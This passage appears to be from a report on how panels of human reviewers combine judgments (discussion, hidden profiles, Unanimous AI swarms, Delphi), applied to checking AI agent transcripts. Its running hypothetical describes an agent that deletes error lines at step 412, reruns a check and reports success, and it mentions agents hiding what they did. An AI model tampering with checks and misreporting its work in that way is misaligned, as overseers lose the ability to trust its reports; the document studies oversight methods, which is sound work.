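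The best evidence that discussion reduces bias comes from group estimation. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with 5,180 audience members at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. The speaker asked eight general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave people 20 seconds to write down each answer. The audience then formed groups of five, each with a sixth person who wrote down the group's answers but didn't join the discussion. The groups had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

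Many groups were missing at least one player's answers, so the main analysis covers the 280 complete groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers, from twenty people who had discussed each question for a minute, had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates, which people gave before any discussion.

People's answers may also improve simply because they think about a question twice. But when Navajas and colleagues averaged people's second answers to the four undiscussed questions, the error fell by less than 3%, so thinking twice explains little of the gain.

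It's harder to know what happened in that minute. The researchers tried to reproduce the group answers from the members' first estimates using seven simple formulas, including the median, a confidence-weighted average and the most confident member's estimate. The real group answers were more accurate than all seven. The researchers then repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 100 students and asked how they had reached agreement. The students rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" 7.7 out of 10, and following whoever sounded most confident 6.3. People may prefer to think that they reasoned, so the questionnaire is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the formulas' failure. Four of the laboratory groups were also enough to beat the average first estimate of the whole audience.

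Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* cites a 2025 follow-up in which Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues attribute the accuracy of group discussion to "collective problem decomposition", or breaking a problem into parts together. One of the original questions shows how this could work. Few people remember that 145 goals were scored at the 2010 World Cup, and the average first guess was 108. But one member may know that there were 64 matches, and another may suggest a bit more than two goals per match. At 2.25 goals per match, the group would answer 144.

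### Why one group was not enough

To see why the researchers needed several groups, it helps to split error into two parts. Suppose the average of m answers comes from a population whose typical answer is off by b (the bias) and whose answers have variance v. If the answers are independent, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + v/m

Adding answers reduces the error from their spread (v) but not from their bias (b). Discussion changed both. The group answers were less biased than the plain averages of their members' first estimates, although the statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.03). Members' second answers were closer together within each group than their first, but the spread between groups grew. One group may have found a good argument while another settled on a bad one.

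To illustrate how these changes interact, suppose people's first estimates are too low by 10 on average, with a variance of 900, while group answers are too low by 5 on average, with a variance of 260 between groups.

| Answers averaged | Squared bias | Variance term | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 first estimates | 100 | 180 | 280 |
| 1 group answer | 25 | 260 | 285 |
| 20 first estimates | 100 | 45 | 145 |
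| 4 group answers | 25 | 65 | 90 |
| 1,400 first estimates | 100 | 0.6 | 100.6 |

A single group has no advantage here, because chance variation in how its one conversation goes offsets its lower bias. Averaging across four groups removes much of that variation and keeps the lower bias.

The real results followed the same pattern. One group's answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' first estimates, and the average of two groups' answers was no more accurate than the average of their ten members' first estimates. With three groups, the average of the group answers was more accurate. Navajas and colleagues also found that averaging individuals' second estimates gave a 26% lower error when the people came from different groups than when the same number of people came from shared groups.

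The experiment therefore supports running several panels that don't hear each other and combining their answers, but it doesn't support replacing five separate votes with one panel discussion. Fifteen or twenty reviewers for each transcript would be expensive, but a company could afford them for a question that affects thousands of later judgments, such as how to word a safety instruction.

The tasks also differed from oversight. The answers were numbers, so one group's overestimate could cancel another's underestimate. Errors cancel less easily when the verdict is "tampered" or "did not tamper". The groups discussed only four questions. Nobody was trying to fool them, whereas an agent may hide what it did, and a model trained on human approval may have learned which explanations people accept. Researchers have since run the design with AI models in place of people, but still without an adversary.

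A different voting rule, such as taking the median, might also have captured some of the gain from discussion. One question asked how often the word "alegría" (joy) appears in a particular song, and the median first guess was exactly right, at 21. Another asked for the price of a barrel of oil in 1970, which was 180 cents. The median guess was 150, but a few very high guesses pulled the raw average up to 6,445. Navajas and colleagues removed extreme answers before averaging, so their comparison was less lopsided than the raw average suggests. On the other two questions, the median was further from the truth than the raw average, so switching to the median would not have replaced discussion.

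### Groups that dwell on what everyone knows

The three people judging the suspect face a hidden profile, a problem in which the facts everyone shares point to the wrong answer and the facts that would correct it are scattered among the members. Groups usually fail at such problems, even though discussion ought to help. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues, in which groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information.

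Part of the trouble is that any member of a group can bring up a fact they all know, while a fact known to only one person comes up only if that person mentions it. *Making better decisions in groups* gives the example of a grant panel with members from different fields, which may concentrate on what everybody understands, such as the applicant's track record. A transcript panel could likewise spend its ten minutes on the agent's final message, which all five members have read, and never get to step 412.

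Sharing the facts doesn't always solve the problem. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, asked students to choose among three candidates for a professorship. The complete information favoured candidate A, but each member of a three-person group received a partial list that favoured candidate B. Only 1 of 15 groups chose A. When every member had all the information from the start, all the groups chose A.

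Other students did the task alone. Some read one partial list, named a favourite, and then received the other two lists. Only 4 of these 16 students chose A, although they now had all the information they needed. Of the 18 students who received all three lists together and named no early favourite, 14 chose A. Faulmüller and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that people who already have a preference examine facts that contradict it more harshly than facts that support it.

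The researchers then calculated how groups of three would do if each member had a 25% chance of being right after seeing all the facts. If one correct member were enough to settle the group's answer ("truth wins"), 58% of groups would choose A, and if the majority decided, 16% would. In fact, 7% did, which is statistically compatible with majority rule and far below the truth-wins figure. The comparison is rough because there were only 15 groups, but it suggests that a member who had worked out the right answer could not count on persuading the other two.

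Repetition makes this problem worse. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018) played recordings about four applicants for a shared flat to people who listened alone. Without repetitions, listeners gave applicant D about 60 points out of 100 and applicant B about 46. When the researchers repeated several of B's strengths and D's weaknesses in slightly different words, B's score rose to 60 and D's fell to 55, even among listeners explicitly told to ignore repetitions. In a second experiment, D kept the lead, but B still gained about 11 points. Reviewers who hear the same reassuring point from three colleagues may therefore give it too much weight, even if they know it's the same point.

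### How to get the missing fact into the conversation

The hidden-profile results show that groups fail to use much of what their members know, but not that the same people would do better by voting. In Faulmüller and colleagues' experiment, 91% of the group members preferred candidate B before the discussion, so a vote would nearly always have chosen B as well. The groups could have corrected this error through discussion, but most didn't.

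The design of the experiments also made failure more likely, because the researchers chose shared facts that would mislead the groups. Nobody knows how often the facts shared by people reviewing AI systems are misleading, although an agent that tampers with a log and then reports success creates a very similar situation. Even so, it is harder to argue a case about a professorship than about a deleted log line. The groups had to weigh one candidate's strengths and weaknesses against another's, and no single fact settled the choice.

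Better procedures help groups make better decisions. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, describe an experiment in which groups either exchanged facts before saying whom they preferred or stated their preferences first. Of the groups that exchanged facts first, 40% found the best candidate, compared with 7% of the others. Groups also did better when members knew who had which information, and when the group's norm was to be critical rather than to reach consensus.

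Disagreement helps if it's real. Groups in which a minority sincerely disagreed shared more information and decided better. When researchers assigned each member a candidate to argue for, the groups brought up more of the facts scattered among members but did not choose better. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, a devil's advocate did improve decisions but also caused more personal friction, and the benefit may be smaller when the facts everyone shares are more misleading.

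Nicholson and colleagues tested a different exercise, in which groups imagined that their decision had gone badly wrong and worked out why. This improved both the sharing of information and the final choice. A transcript panel could do the same before it clears an agent, by imagining that the agent was later found to have tampered with the record and asking where the tampering would have happened.

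Together these results suggest a procedure in which each reviewer takes one part of the record, everyone knows who has which part, and each reports what they found before anyone gives a verdict. Listing each finding once in writing would reduce the effect of repetition. This procedure is still an extrapolation from hiring exercises, and 60% of the groups that began by sharing facts got the answer wrong.

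### Eight conversations about how a chatbot should behave

There may be no best answer for a group to find when the question is what standard to apply. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind used discussion to find out what people wanted from a chatbot. They ran eight online focus groups in the United States with 44 people from four communities: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Each participant first rated six to nine chatbot conversations for appropriateness on a seven-point scale and gave reasons. A moderator then led a 90-minute discussion. Participants didn't have to agree, and they privately rated each conversation again after talking about it.

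In one of the conversations, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate and mentions having worked for five years as a software engineer. The chatbot replies that the user therefore no longer counts as underprivileged. One participant said it should have admitted that it couldn't tell and sent the user to someone who could. Another worried that the chatbot's reply might put people off applying. Two of the researchers turned comments like these into rules, for example that a chatbot should not assume anything about a user's identity, preferences or intentions that the user hasn't stated. They kept every rule that either of them found, and had 38 after merging duplicates.

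The researchers sorted these rules into categories and compared them with the published rules for three models: Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and DeepMind's Sparrow. A rule could belong to more than one category. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the classifications in the community rules, 4% in Sparrow's and none in the other two. Avoiding harm accounted for 11% in the community rules, compared with 31% to 73% in the developers' rules.

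Discussion can't be credited with all of this difference. The researchers had chosen ambiguous conversations about the participants' own communities, so participants were bound to raise fairness more than weapons. Participants had also written down reasons before they met, and the study had no comparison group that only filled in the form. The study shows that people can explain their objections in enough detail to write rules from them, but a good questionnaire might have produced many of the same rules.

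No answer key exists for whether the scholarship reply was appropriate, so accuracy is the wrong measure here. Better tests are whether participants would give the same rating a week later, whether new reviewers can apply the resulting rule consistently, and whether the people the rule concerns accept it as a fair statement of their view. Bergman and colleagues began to test the last of these by asking outside experts to check the rules against what participants had said. Separate groups for each community also let people raise concerns that a general majority might have outvoted.

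Nine to twelve people can't represent a community, however, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* lists small size among the known weaknesses of focus groups. Deliberative polls combine discussion with larger, representative samples. One on AI chatbots, run with Meta, had 1,545 participants, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported that some opinions changed substantially after the discussions. Ratings from before the discussions are a better guide to how users will react to the chatbot, because those users won't have spent hours discussing it. Ratings from afterwards better show what people would accept once they had heard the arguments, so which ratings are more useful depends on what the developer wants to know.

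### A chatbot as the discussion partner

Discussion is hard to organise partly because people have to be available at the same time. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) replaced the other people with a language model, Claude 3 Haiku. They told it to ask annotators Socratic questions about their reasons and not to bring in outside knowledge. It could therefore challenge a bad reason or clarify the question, but it could not contribute findings of its own, as a colleague could.

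The 133 participants each labelled one product review that might be sarcastic and one sentence that might express a relation between two things, for example whether "Litvinenko died of radioactive poisoning … in his home in London" expresses that he lived in London. They discussed each label with the model and could then change it. The researchers compared the results with those of a 2018 study by Schaekermann and colleagues, in which people discussed items from the same two sets with each other.

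Participants changed 24% of their labels on the relation task, compared with 8% in the earlier study. On the sarcasm task they changed 6%, compared with 11%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had correct answers for 21 of the relation sentences, and accuracy on those rose from 54% to 65%, compared with a rise from 47% to 49% in the earlier study.

The improvement, from 38 correct labels out of 71 before the conversation to 46 afterwards, is less impressive than it looks. Most of the change came from people switching from "expressed" to "not expressed", and the published figures imply that "not expressed" was correct for 45 of the 71. Somebody who gave that answer every time would have scored 63%. The model also sometimes gave annotators an incorrect rule, that a sentence had to state the relation outright rather than imply it. Following that rule would lead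 people to choose "not expressed" more often, so the mistake may account for some of the gain.

The comparison with human discussion is also loose, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to talk to the model or to each other, and didn't include a group that reconsidered its labels alone. Navajas and colleagues had used their undiscussed questions as that kind of control.

For the sarcastic reviews, which had no correct answers, the conversations may be more useful than the changed labels. One participant called a review sarcastic because of its title, "Love at First Sip? Not". The model asked whether a plainer title would have changed the label, and the participant said it would. A developer can use that exchange to write a clearer instruction, but couldn't do so from a vote of "sarcastic" alone.

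Confidence rose far more than accuracy did. Across both tasks, participants were very sure of 58% of their labels before the conversations and 85% afterwards. Khadar and colleagues treat this as a benefit, because people who have thought through their reasons may hold their view more firmly. But one participant felt more confident because the chatbot had understood their explanation, and the chatbot sometimes approved poor reasoning. If a developer weights votes by confidence, labels that the chatbot has merely approved will count for more.

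## The case for real-time human swarms

Human swarms are meant to let people influence each other without a senior or talkative colleague dominating. The idea comes from honeybees, whose scouts search for a new nest site and "dance" for the ones they find until one has enough support and the colony moves there. Louis Rosenberg, an engineer who runs the company Unanimous AI, developed software in the mid-2010s that lets people do something similar online. Nearly all the research on human swarms comes from this company or uses its software, and none of the main experiments is about judging AI systems.

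### Pulling a puck towards an answer

In a graphical swarm, people steer a marker on a shared screen. *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2019) describes how radiologists used one to diagnose pneumonia. Each radiologist first looked at a chest X-ray alone and privately entered a probability. The group then logged on to a screen with a puck in the middle, surrounded by five targets for probability ranges from 0–5% to 85–100%. Each radiologist used a mouse to move a magnet that pulled the puck towards the range they favoured. They couldn't talk and didn't know who the others were, but they could all see the puck move, and they could keep pulling the same way, pull less hard or switch targets. Every group brought the puck to a target within 60 seconds.

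A magnet pulls harder when it is closer to the puck. Because the puck keeps moving, anyone who stops adjusting their magnet loses influence. The software also compares how members behave over time and gives more weight to those who seem more convinced. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it weighs a steady pull against a wavering one.

After the puck reaches a target, a published formula turns the pulls into a more exact probability. If F(i) is the total pull towards range i, that range gets the weight

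w(i) = F(i)² / (the sum of F² over all five ranges)

and the final probability is the weighted average of the ranges' midpoints. In one session, the radiologists were split between 0–5% and 5–25%, which have midpoints of 2.5% and 15%. The formula gave 11.1%, which implies about one and a half times as much pull towards the higher range.

Squaring the pulls favours the larger side. Suppose Mara and her four colleagues judge the database agent this way and all pull equally hard, Mara towards 85–100% and the others towards 5–25%. Together, the others have four times her pull and so sixteen times her weight, which makes the result about 20%. Without squaring, it would be 30.5%. A lone dissenter has less influence than in a plain average unless she pulls harder than the others or gets somebody to switch.

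### Carrying arguments between small groups

Participants can't explain their views by moving a puck, so in 2023 the company introduced a conversational swarm, in which they type their reasons. Its designers say that conversation works best among four to seven people, because members of larger groups get less time to speak and respond to each other less. So they split a large group into small chat rooms and use AI agents to connect the rooms.

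*Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights* (Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann, 2023) describes a session with 81 people in 15 rooms. In each room, a language model called an observer agent read the chat in batches, picked out new suggestions and the reasons for and against them, and estimated how strongly people held their views. A surrogate agent then put those points to another room in the first person, as if it were a participant.

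A language model read each chat every few messages and scored how much each person favoured each option, from −3 to +3. If someone hadn't mentioned an option, their score for it was 0. The option with the highest average score became the group's answer, without a final vote.

Later versions pass on arguments more selectively. *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) describes a "matching engine" that tracks which arguments each room has already heard. It sends a room only new arguments, choosing those most likely to challenge the room's prevailing view. Participants also see a live chart of support, at first only for their own room and later for the whole group. This delay is meant to reduce early pressure to conform.

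In principle, the matching engine could stop groups from dwelling on what everyone already knows. Suppose 30 people in six rooms review the database agent, and only Mara's room has heard about the deleted log lines. Her point is new to the other five rooms and contradicts what most people there believe, so the engine should send it to all of them.

### What a steady pull is supposed to reveal

Rosenberg's main argument for swarms is that behaviour reveals conviction better than a stated vote. A vote counts a guess the same as a confident answer. Asking for a confidence rating helps only if people rate themselves well, and two people who both say "70% sure" may mean different things. In a swarm, members have to keep backing their answer while others pull against it. Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2018) explain in *Artificial Swarm Intelligence employed to Amplify Diagnostic Accuracy in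 Radiology* that the software distinguishes entrenched, flexible and fickle members and weights them accordingly. In the conversational version, the model also uses people's responses to counterarguments. In an interview for Thriving on Overload, *Louis Rosenberg on conversational swarm intelligence* (2024), Rosenberg contrasted this "collective conviction" with adding up people's gut reactions.

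How a swarm reaches an answer may be informative too. Unanimous AI's *Conviction Analysis for Swarm AI* (2019) points out that a swarm reaches some answers with high confidence and others only after a conflict. A company could use this difference to decide which transcripts need a second panel.

Swarms do more than take the average of people's first opinions. In *Swarm Behavior Analysis* (2020), ten groups of 21 to 25 people answered 25 questions on a five-point scale, first in a survey and then as a swarm. People's positions at the start of each swarm were much like the survey answers, but the average position then shifted significantly. The shift shows that members influenced each other, but not that they became more accurate.

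*Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task* (Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a baseball study that tests more directly whether conviction goes with accuracy. Groups of 20 to 25 fans predicted the winners of 59 games in a conversational swarm. The researchers called a forecast "high confidence" when the group expected a team to win by at least 1.5 runs. These forecasts were right in 78% of 27 games, compared with the 57% that bookmakers' odds implied. The other forecasts were right in only 41% of 32 games.

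That is a large difference, but a predicted margin isn't quite the same as conviction, since a group can be sure that a game will be close. Over all 59 games, the groups were correct about 34 times, or 58%, compared with the roughly 55% implied by the odds. Most of the headline result therefore comes from how the researchers divided the games. Rosenberg and colleagues could have run a second test in their 2026 basketball study, where groups chose between a high-confidence and a low-confidence bet on each game. They reported accuracy by how much people had talked, but not by the size of the bet.

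Even if the pull on a puck measured a reviewer's conviction perfectly, it wouldn't show overseers the reason for it. A reviewer who refuses to budge may have seen the deleted log lines or may just be stubborn, and one who gives way may have reconsidered the evidence or lost their nerve. Asking reviewers on a form which step worries them would separate those who have evidence from those who don't.

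### Radiologists against their own average

The medical studies most resemble oversight, because experts look at a case and decide whether something is wrong. In 2018, Rosenberg and colleagues had eight radiologists assess 50 chest X-rays. Alone, they were right 73% of the time on average. As a swarm, they were right 82% of the time, which cut errors by a third. But the researchers didn't report how accurate the average or majority of the eight private answers would have been. Combining opinions usually beats a typical individual, so we can't tell from this study whether the swarm combined them better than averaging or a majority vote would have.

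Patel and colleagues made that comparison a year later, with 13 radiologists from Stanford and Duke in two groups. Both groups judged the same 50 X-rays. The researchers checked the answers against later scans and the patients' treatment and recovery.

| Method | Group A (7 radiologists) | Group B (6 radiologists) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical individual | 37 of 50 correct | 39 of 50 correct |
| Majority of private answers | 39 | 40 |
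| Average of private probabilities | 40 | 40 |
| Swarm | 42 | 42 |

In each group, the swarm diagnosed two more X-rays correctly than a plain average did. Across the two groups, averaging alone accounts for about half of the swarm's advantage over a typical individual. The Brier score (the squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better) was 0.134 for the swarms and 0.140 for the averages, a difference that was not statistically significant. The difference in correct diagnoses was significant when Patel and colleagues pooled the two groups, but pooling counted 50 X-rays as 100 cases because each group judged all of them.

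Part of the swarm's lead may also come from the formula that squares the pulls. The researchers could have tested whether a similar weighting of the private probabilities helped without any interaction, but they reported only the plain average.

They also tested swarms as a second opinion on a machine's diagnoses. An AI model called CheXMax judged all 50 X-rays, and the swarms' answers replaced its own on the 20 where its confidence was lowest. Two swarms judged those 20, giving 40 diagnoses. They overruled the model on 11 and were right on 10 of those, which raised overall accuracy from 82% to about 91%. This suggests groups of people can be most useful on cases where a model is uncertain. But it's unclear from the study whether the radiologists' average would have corrected the same cases.

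The apparent benefit was larger in a study of knee scans at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In *Utilizing a Digital Swarm Intelligence Platform to Improve Consensus Among Radiologists*, Shah, Astuto Arouche Nunes and colleagues (2022) asked three experienced radiologists and five residents (doctors in training) to look for meniscus damage in 36 scans. Each person first read the scans alone. At least 15 days later, each group read them again and answered as a swarm. The researchers compared the answers with what surgeons had found in the same knees.

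The UCSF Center for Intelligent Imaging describes the experienced radiologists' rise in kappa, from 0.11 for their majority vote to 0.34 for the swarm, as a 23% improvement in agreement. For the five residents, kappa rose from 0.07 to 0.37. The confidence intervals for the experienced radiologists overlapped, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to establish a significant difference.

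The improvement came almost entirely from fewer false alarms. The experienced radiologists' majority vote correctly cleared 2 of the 15 healthy knees, and their swarm cleared 8. But the majority vote caught all 21 damaged knees, while the swarm missed 2. The residents' majority vote had cleared no healthy knees, so almost any method that made them less ready to see damage would have improved agreement. A developer checking transcripts for misconduct might well prefer the majority vote, accepting more false alarms to avoid missing real cases.

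### Football fans, puzzles and gumballs

The conversational studies have mostly used sport and puzzles. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), groups of 25 to 30 American football fans picked five fantasy players within a budget each week for 11 weeks, first alone and then together as a swarm. On average, the swarm's team outscored 66% of the individual teams. It scored 86.8 points a week, compared with 77.2 for the median individual (p = 0.020).

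The swarm also beat a team made up of the most popular choice for each position, but that was a weak comparison because the team scored only 74.2 points, less than the median individual. One budget has to cover all the players, so the most popular quarterback and the most popular receiver may not fit together in a good team. A vote on complete teams would have been a fairer test. Even so, the experiment supports using discussion when the parts of a decision depend on each other.

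The group IQ test produced the biggest gain. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024) used Raven's matrices, in which people choose which of eight images completes a pattern. Groups of about 35 people, split into seven rooms, had four minutes per question and got 80.5% right. Another 35 people, working alone, averaged 45.7%. The researchers also simulated a vote by drawing from the individual answers. They divided these into small groups, took the most popular answer in each and then the most popular answer across the groups. The simulated vote scored 64.1%.

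The two-stage vote ignored how divided each group was, but a better rule probably wouldn't close a 16-point gap, so talking must have helped. It is much less clear that the AI agents helped. As with the card puzzle, anyone who spots the pattern in a matrix can explain it to the others, and the study had no groups that talked in separate rooms without agents to connect them.

This missing comparison matters because the groups in Buenos Aires did well without hearing each other. Connecting groups could spread a good argument to all of them, or a mistake, which would lose the benefit of averaging. The company could find out just by running the same rooms with the agents switched off.

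The gain in an earlier test of the graphical version also looks modest compared with that from a vote. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the groups in Willcox and Rosenberg's *Swarm Intelligence Amplifies the IQ of Collaborating Teams* gained 14 IQ points by pulling a puck, while the simulated vote in the later study gained 15. The people and the groups were different, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think pulling a puck did better than counting votes.

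The other conversational results rest on less evidence. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a Pilot Study* (2023), 241 people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar from a photograph, and the swarm's error was half that of their average survey answer, but the study used only one jar. In the basketball study, the researchers set aside six toss-ups, and the swarms picked the right side in 31 of the remaining 50 games, against an expected 25 (p = 0.059). The researchers collected a private forecast from every participant before each discussion. They compared the swarm with the typical individual, who was right 52% of the time, but not with the majority of those forecasts.

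They also found that accuracy rose to 68% when they left out the quarter of games that people had discussed least. In the baseball study, the researchers had instead split the games at the average rate of conversation. Changing the cut-off between studies makes it easier to find a favourable result by chance.

### Second looks and missing controls

In the medical, football and basketball studies, people gave a private answer first and then considered the same item again in the swarm. Some of the improvement could come from the extra time. Experiments on discussion suggest this effect is usually small. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025), people who saw the questions twice without discussing them went from 76.6% correct to 77.3%, while people who discussed them improved significantly. But the pneumonia swarms were only four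 percentage points ahead of the average, so even a small effect could account for part of their lead. A control group that reconsidered each X-ray alone for another minute would have measured how much of the lead came from the extra time.

No independent team appears to have replicated any of the main swarm results. Company staff helped write both pneumonia studies and all the conversational ones. Everyone who wrote the knee study worked at UCSF, but they used the company's software, and their own centre describes the project as a collaboration with the company. The closest thing to an independent test is Magoulas's *The wisdom of the crowd versus the power of the swarm* (2023), a master's thesis from Erasmus University Rotterdam. Magoulas set out to compare swarms with the wisdom of the crowd on general-knowledge questions about percentages, so the thesis doesn't replicate the medical or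 conversational studies.

The company's best-controlled experiment tests a slightly different idea, that adding an AI agent to a group's discussion improves its forecasts. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) randomly chose half of their small groups to receive an AI agent that followed the chat, searched the internet and volunteered facts. All the groups discussed the same baseball games for the same time. Groups with the agent picked the winner 76.4% of the time, against 60.0% for groups without it (p = 0.050). The agent made no significant difference to forecasts of the total number of runs.

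The experiment shows that an agent can make a discussion better informed but can also sway people towards the wrong side. In an example from the paper, a group favoured Boston over San Francisco, but its support for Boston weakened after the agent reported that San Francisco's pitcher had been playing well. The group still picked Boston, which won.

### Swarming over an agent's transcript

Nobody appears to have published a test of a swarm on AI behaviour. The closest conversational study had 48 people discuss the risks that AI poses to society. Rosenberg and colleagues report that participants wrote 51% more than people in an ordinary chat room, but this doesn't measure whether they were right. Patel and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both suggest using swarms to label medical images for training AI, which would provide training data but not a judgement of what a model did.

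A graphical swarm would take little time to try. If five reviewers have already read 50 transcripts, a minute of swarming on each adds about four hours of work in total. But swarming suits X-rays better than agent transcripts, because a radiologist can look over a whole X-ray in a minute and everyone in the group has seen the same image. An agent's transcript may run to hundreds of steps, and members who skimmed step 412 will learn nothing about it from watching the puck. They will only see which way the group is moving, which invites herding. Anonymity protects a junior reviewer from a senior one's influence, but the junior reviewer can still see when the other four are pulling the other way.

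A conversational swarm can carry evidence between rooms, but it gives a language model much control over the result. The model selects what to take from each room, phrases it, chooses where to send it and estimates how strongly each person holds their view. An accurate report from Mara's room would say that the agent deleted eleven error lines at step 412 and then reran the check. A vague summary such as "some members have doubts about the logs" would give people in the other rooms nothing to look up. The model could also mistake a cautious reviewer for an undecided one when it works out the verdict. Rosenberg and colleagues checked the preference labels by hand and considered them highly accurate, but their 2023 paper gives no error rate.

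The risk is greater if the same model, or a closely related one, wrote the transcript under review. It may rate the agent's excuse as convincing for the same reason that the agent produced it, and then pass the excuse on to every room as a good counterargument. The matching engine selects arguments by how strongly they challenge a room's view, so it can select a false one.

Some of this is easy to guard against. The agents could quote people word for word and link every claim to a step in the transcript, so that anyone can check it. Reviewers could enter a private verdict before and after the session, so that no model has to infer their votes and the developer can see who changed their mind. The developer could also use a carrier model from another company and have people compare a sample of its messages with the original chats. None of the published swarm studies reports how often the carriers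 distorted or left out a point, so a developer would have to measure that before relying on them.

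## The case for voting first and discussing only what is contested

Independent votes record disagreement and take little effort to collect, while discussion lets one reviewer show the others what they missed. To try to get both benefits, a group can have everyone judge alone and then discuss only the items that seem to need it. Researchers have studied parts of this procedure for more than half a century, mostly with estimates of facts and figures. They have rarely tested the whole procedure, and hardly ever on AI behaviour.

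### The procedure

Suppose Mara and her four colleagues have 1,000 agent transcripts to judge. They could work like this:

1. Each reviewer reads the transcript alone and writes down a verdict, a probability and a short reason. Mara can note "error lines deleted at step 412" before she finds out that the other four saw nothing wrong.
2. A rule chosen in advance picks the items to discuss. This saves time on easy items, and nobody senior can wave a disputed one through.
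3. The group discusses those items, starting from the written reasons without the names. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for people who run clinical trials, recommends showing first answers anonymously so that seniority and reputation don't sway anyone.
4. Everyone judges the item again in private. A reviewer who isn't persuaded can say so without holding up a meeting, which weakens the pressure to conform.
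5. A fixed rule combines the second judgments, so the chair doesn't get to decide what the group thinks.
6. The developer keeps both rounds. An analyst can see who changed their mind and what reason they had heard, and if the discussion went badly, the original votes are still there to use.

The rule in step 2 determines how many items the group discusses and which ones it skips. If each of five reviewers is independently right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, they will disagree on 41% of items but split three to two on only 8%. Discussing only the close votes therefore takes little time, but it would skip the transcript on which Mara disagrees with the other four. A better rule might be to discuss the close votes plus any item where a lone dissenter has cited something the others can check.

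### Delphi and estimate-talk-estimate

The procedure descends from the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer began to develop at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1953. Members of a Delphi panel never meet. They answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again, sometimes for several rounds. The median of the last round becomes the group's answer. Dalkey (1969) wrote in *The Delphi Method* that anonymity limits the influence of dominant people, that controlled feedback cuts out talk that has little to do with the problem, and that using the median reduces the pressure to conform, because the group can finish without agreeing.

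Dalkey tested the method on students with questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. In one experiment, two groups of five answered 20 questions, half by discussion and half by anonymous questionnaire. The questionnaire gave the more accurate answer on 13 questions and discussion on seven, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw a summary of the group's answers and answered again. The summary made the group's median more accurate on eight questions and less accurate on four. The participants then talked in groups of two or three and answered a third time, which improved nine answers and worsened eight.

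Estimate-talk-estimate replaces Delphi's written feedback with a conversation. People estimate alone, talk, and then estimate alone again, and the result is the mean or median of their final estimates. It is the earlier method most similar to the mixed procedure, but studies comparing it with Delphi have given conflicting results. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) reports that a 1973 study by Gustafson and colleagues found estimate-talk-estimate more accurate than both Delphi and ordinary meetings. Two later studies found no difference between estimate-talk-estimate and Delphi. One of them, Fischer's *When oracles fail* (1981), concluded that pooling several experts' forecasts helps substantially but that the method of pooling probably matters little.

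Graefe and Armstrong had 227 students estimate percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 and over in 2000, using different group methods. The average error was 5.6 percentage points for Delphi, 5.9 for estimate-talk-estimate and 7.2 for ordinary meetings. With only 11 groups per method, these differences were not statistically significant. Only Delphi was significantly more accurate than a plain average of its members' first estimates. Participants liked estimate-talk-estimate best, which may matter to a company that needs the same reviewers every week.

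*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999), a review, found that Delphi beat a simple combination of separate opinions in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, it won in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. These counts don't show the size of the differences, but Delphi's structured rounds seem to do at least as well as a meeting, and usually a little better.

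Talking can probably help a transcript panel more than these experiments suggest. Graefe and Armstrong chose questions on which nobody was likely to have special knowledge, so members had little to tell each other. They expected structured methods to help more when members hold different information, as when only one reviewer has compared the logs.

More recent versions keep the conversation but don't ask for agreement. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), 76 people in eight groups forecast 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of days with water above 28°C. Participants estimated privately, saw how their answers compared, discussed them and estimated privately again. The second estimates were better, and the discussion also cleared up ambiguous wording. Hemming and colleagues warn against assuming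 that a group should reach consensus, and Dalkey had earlier pointed out that convergence is harmful if the answer is wrong. RAND's current guidance, by contrast, describes Delphi as a way to develop consensus (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, 2023).

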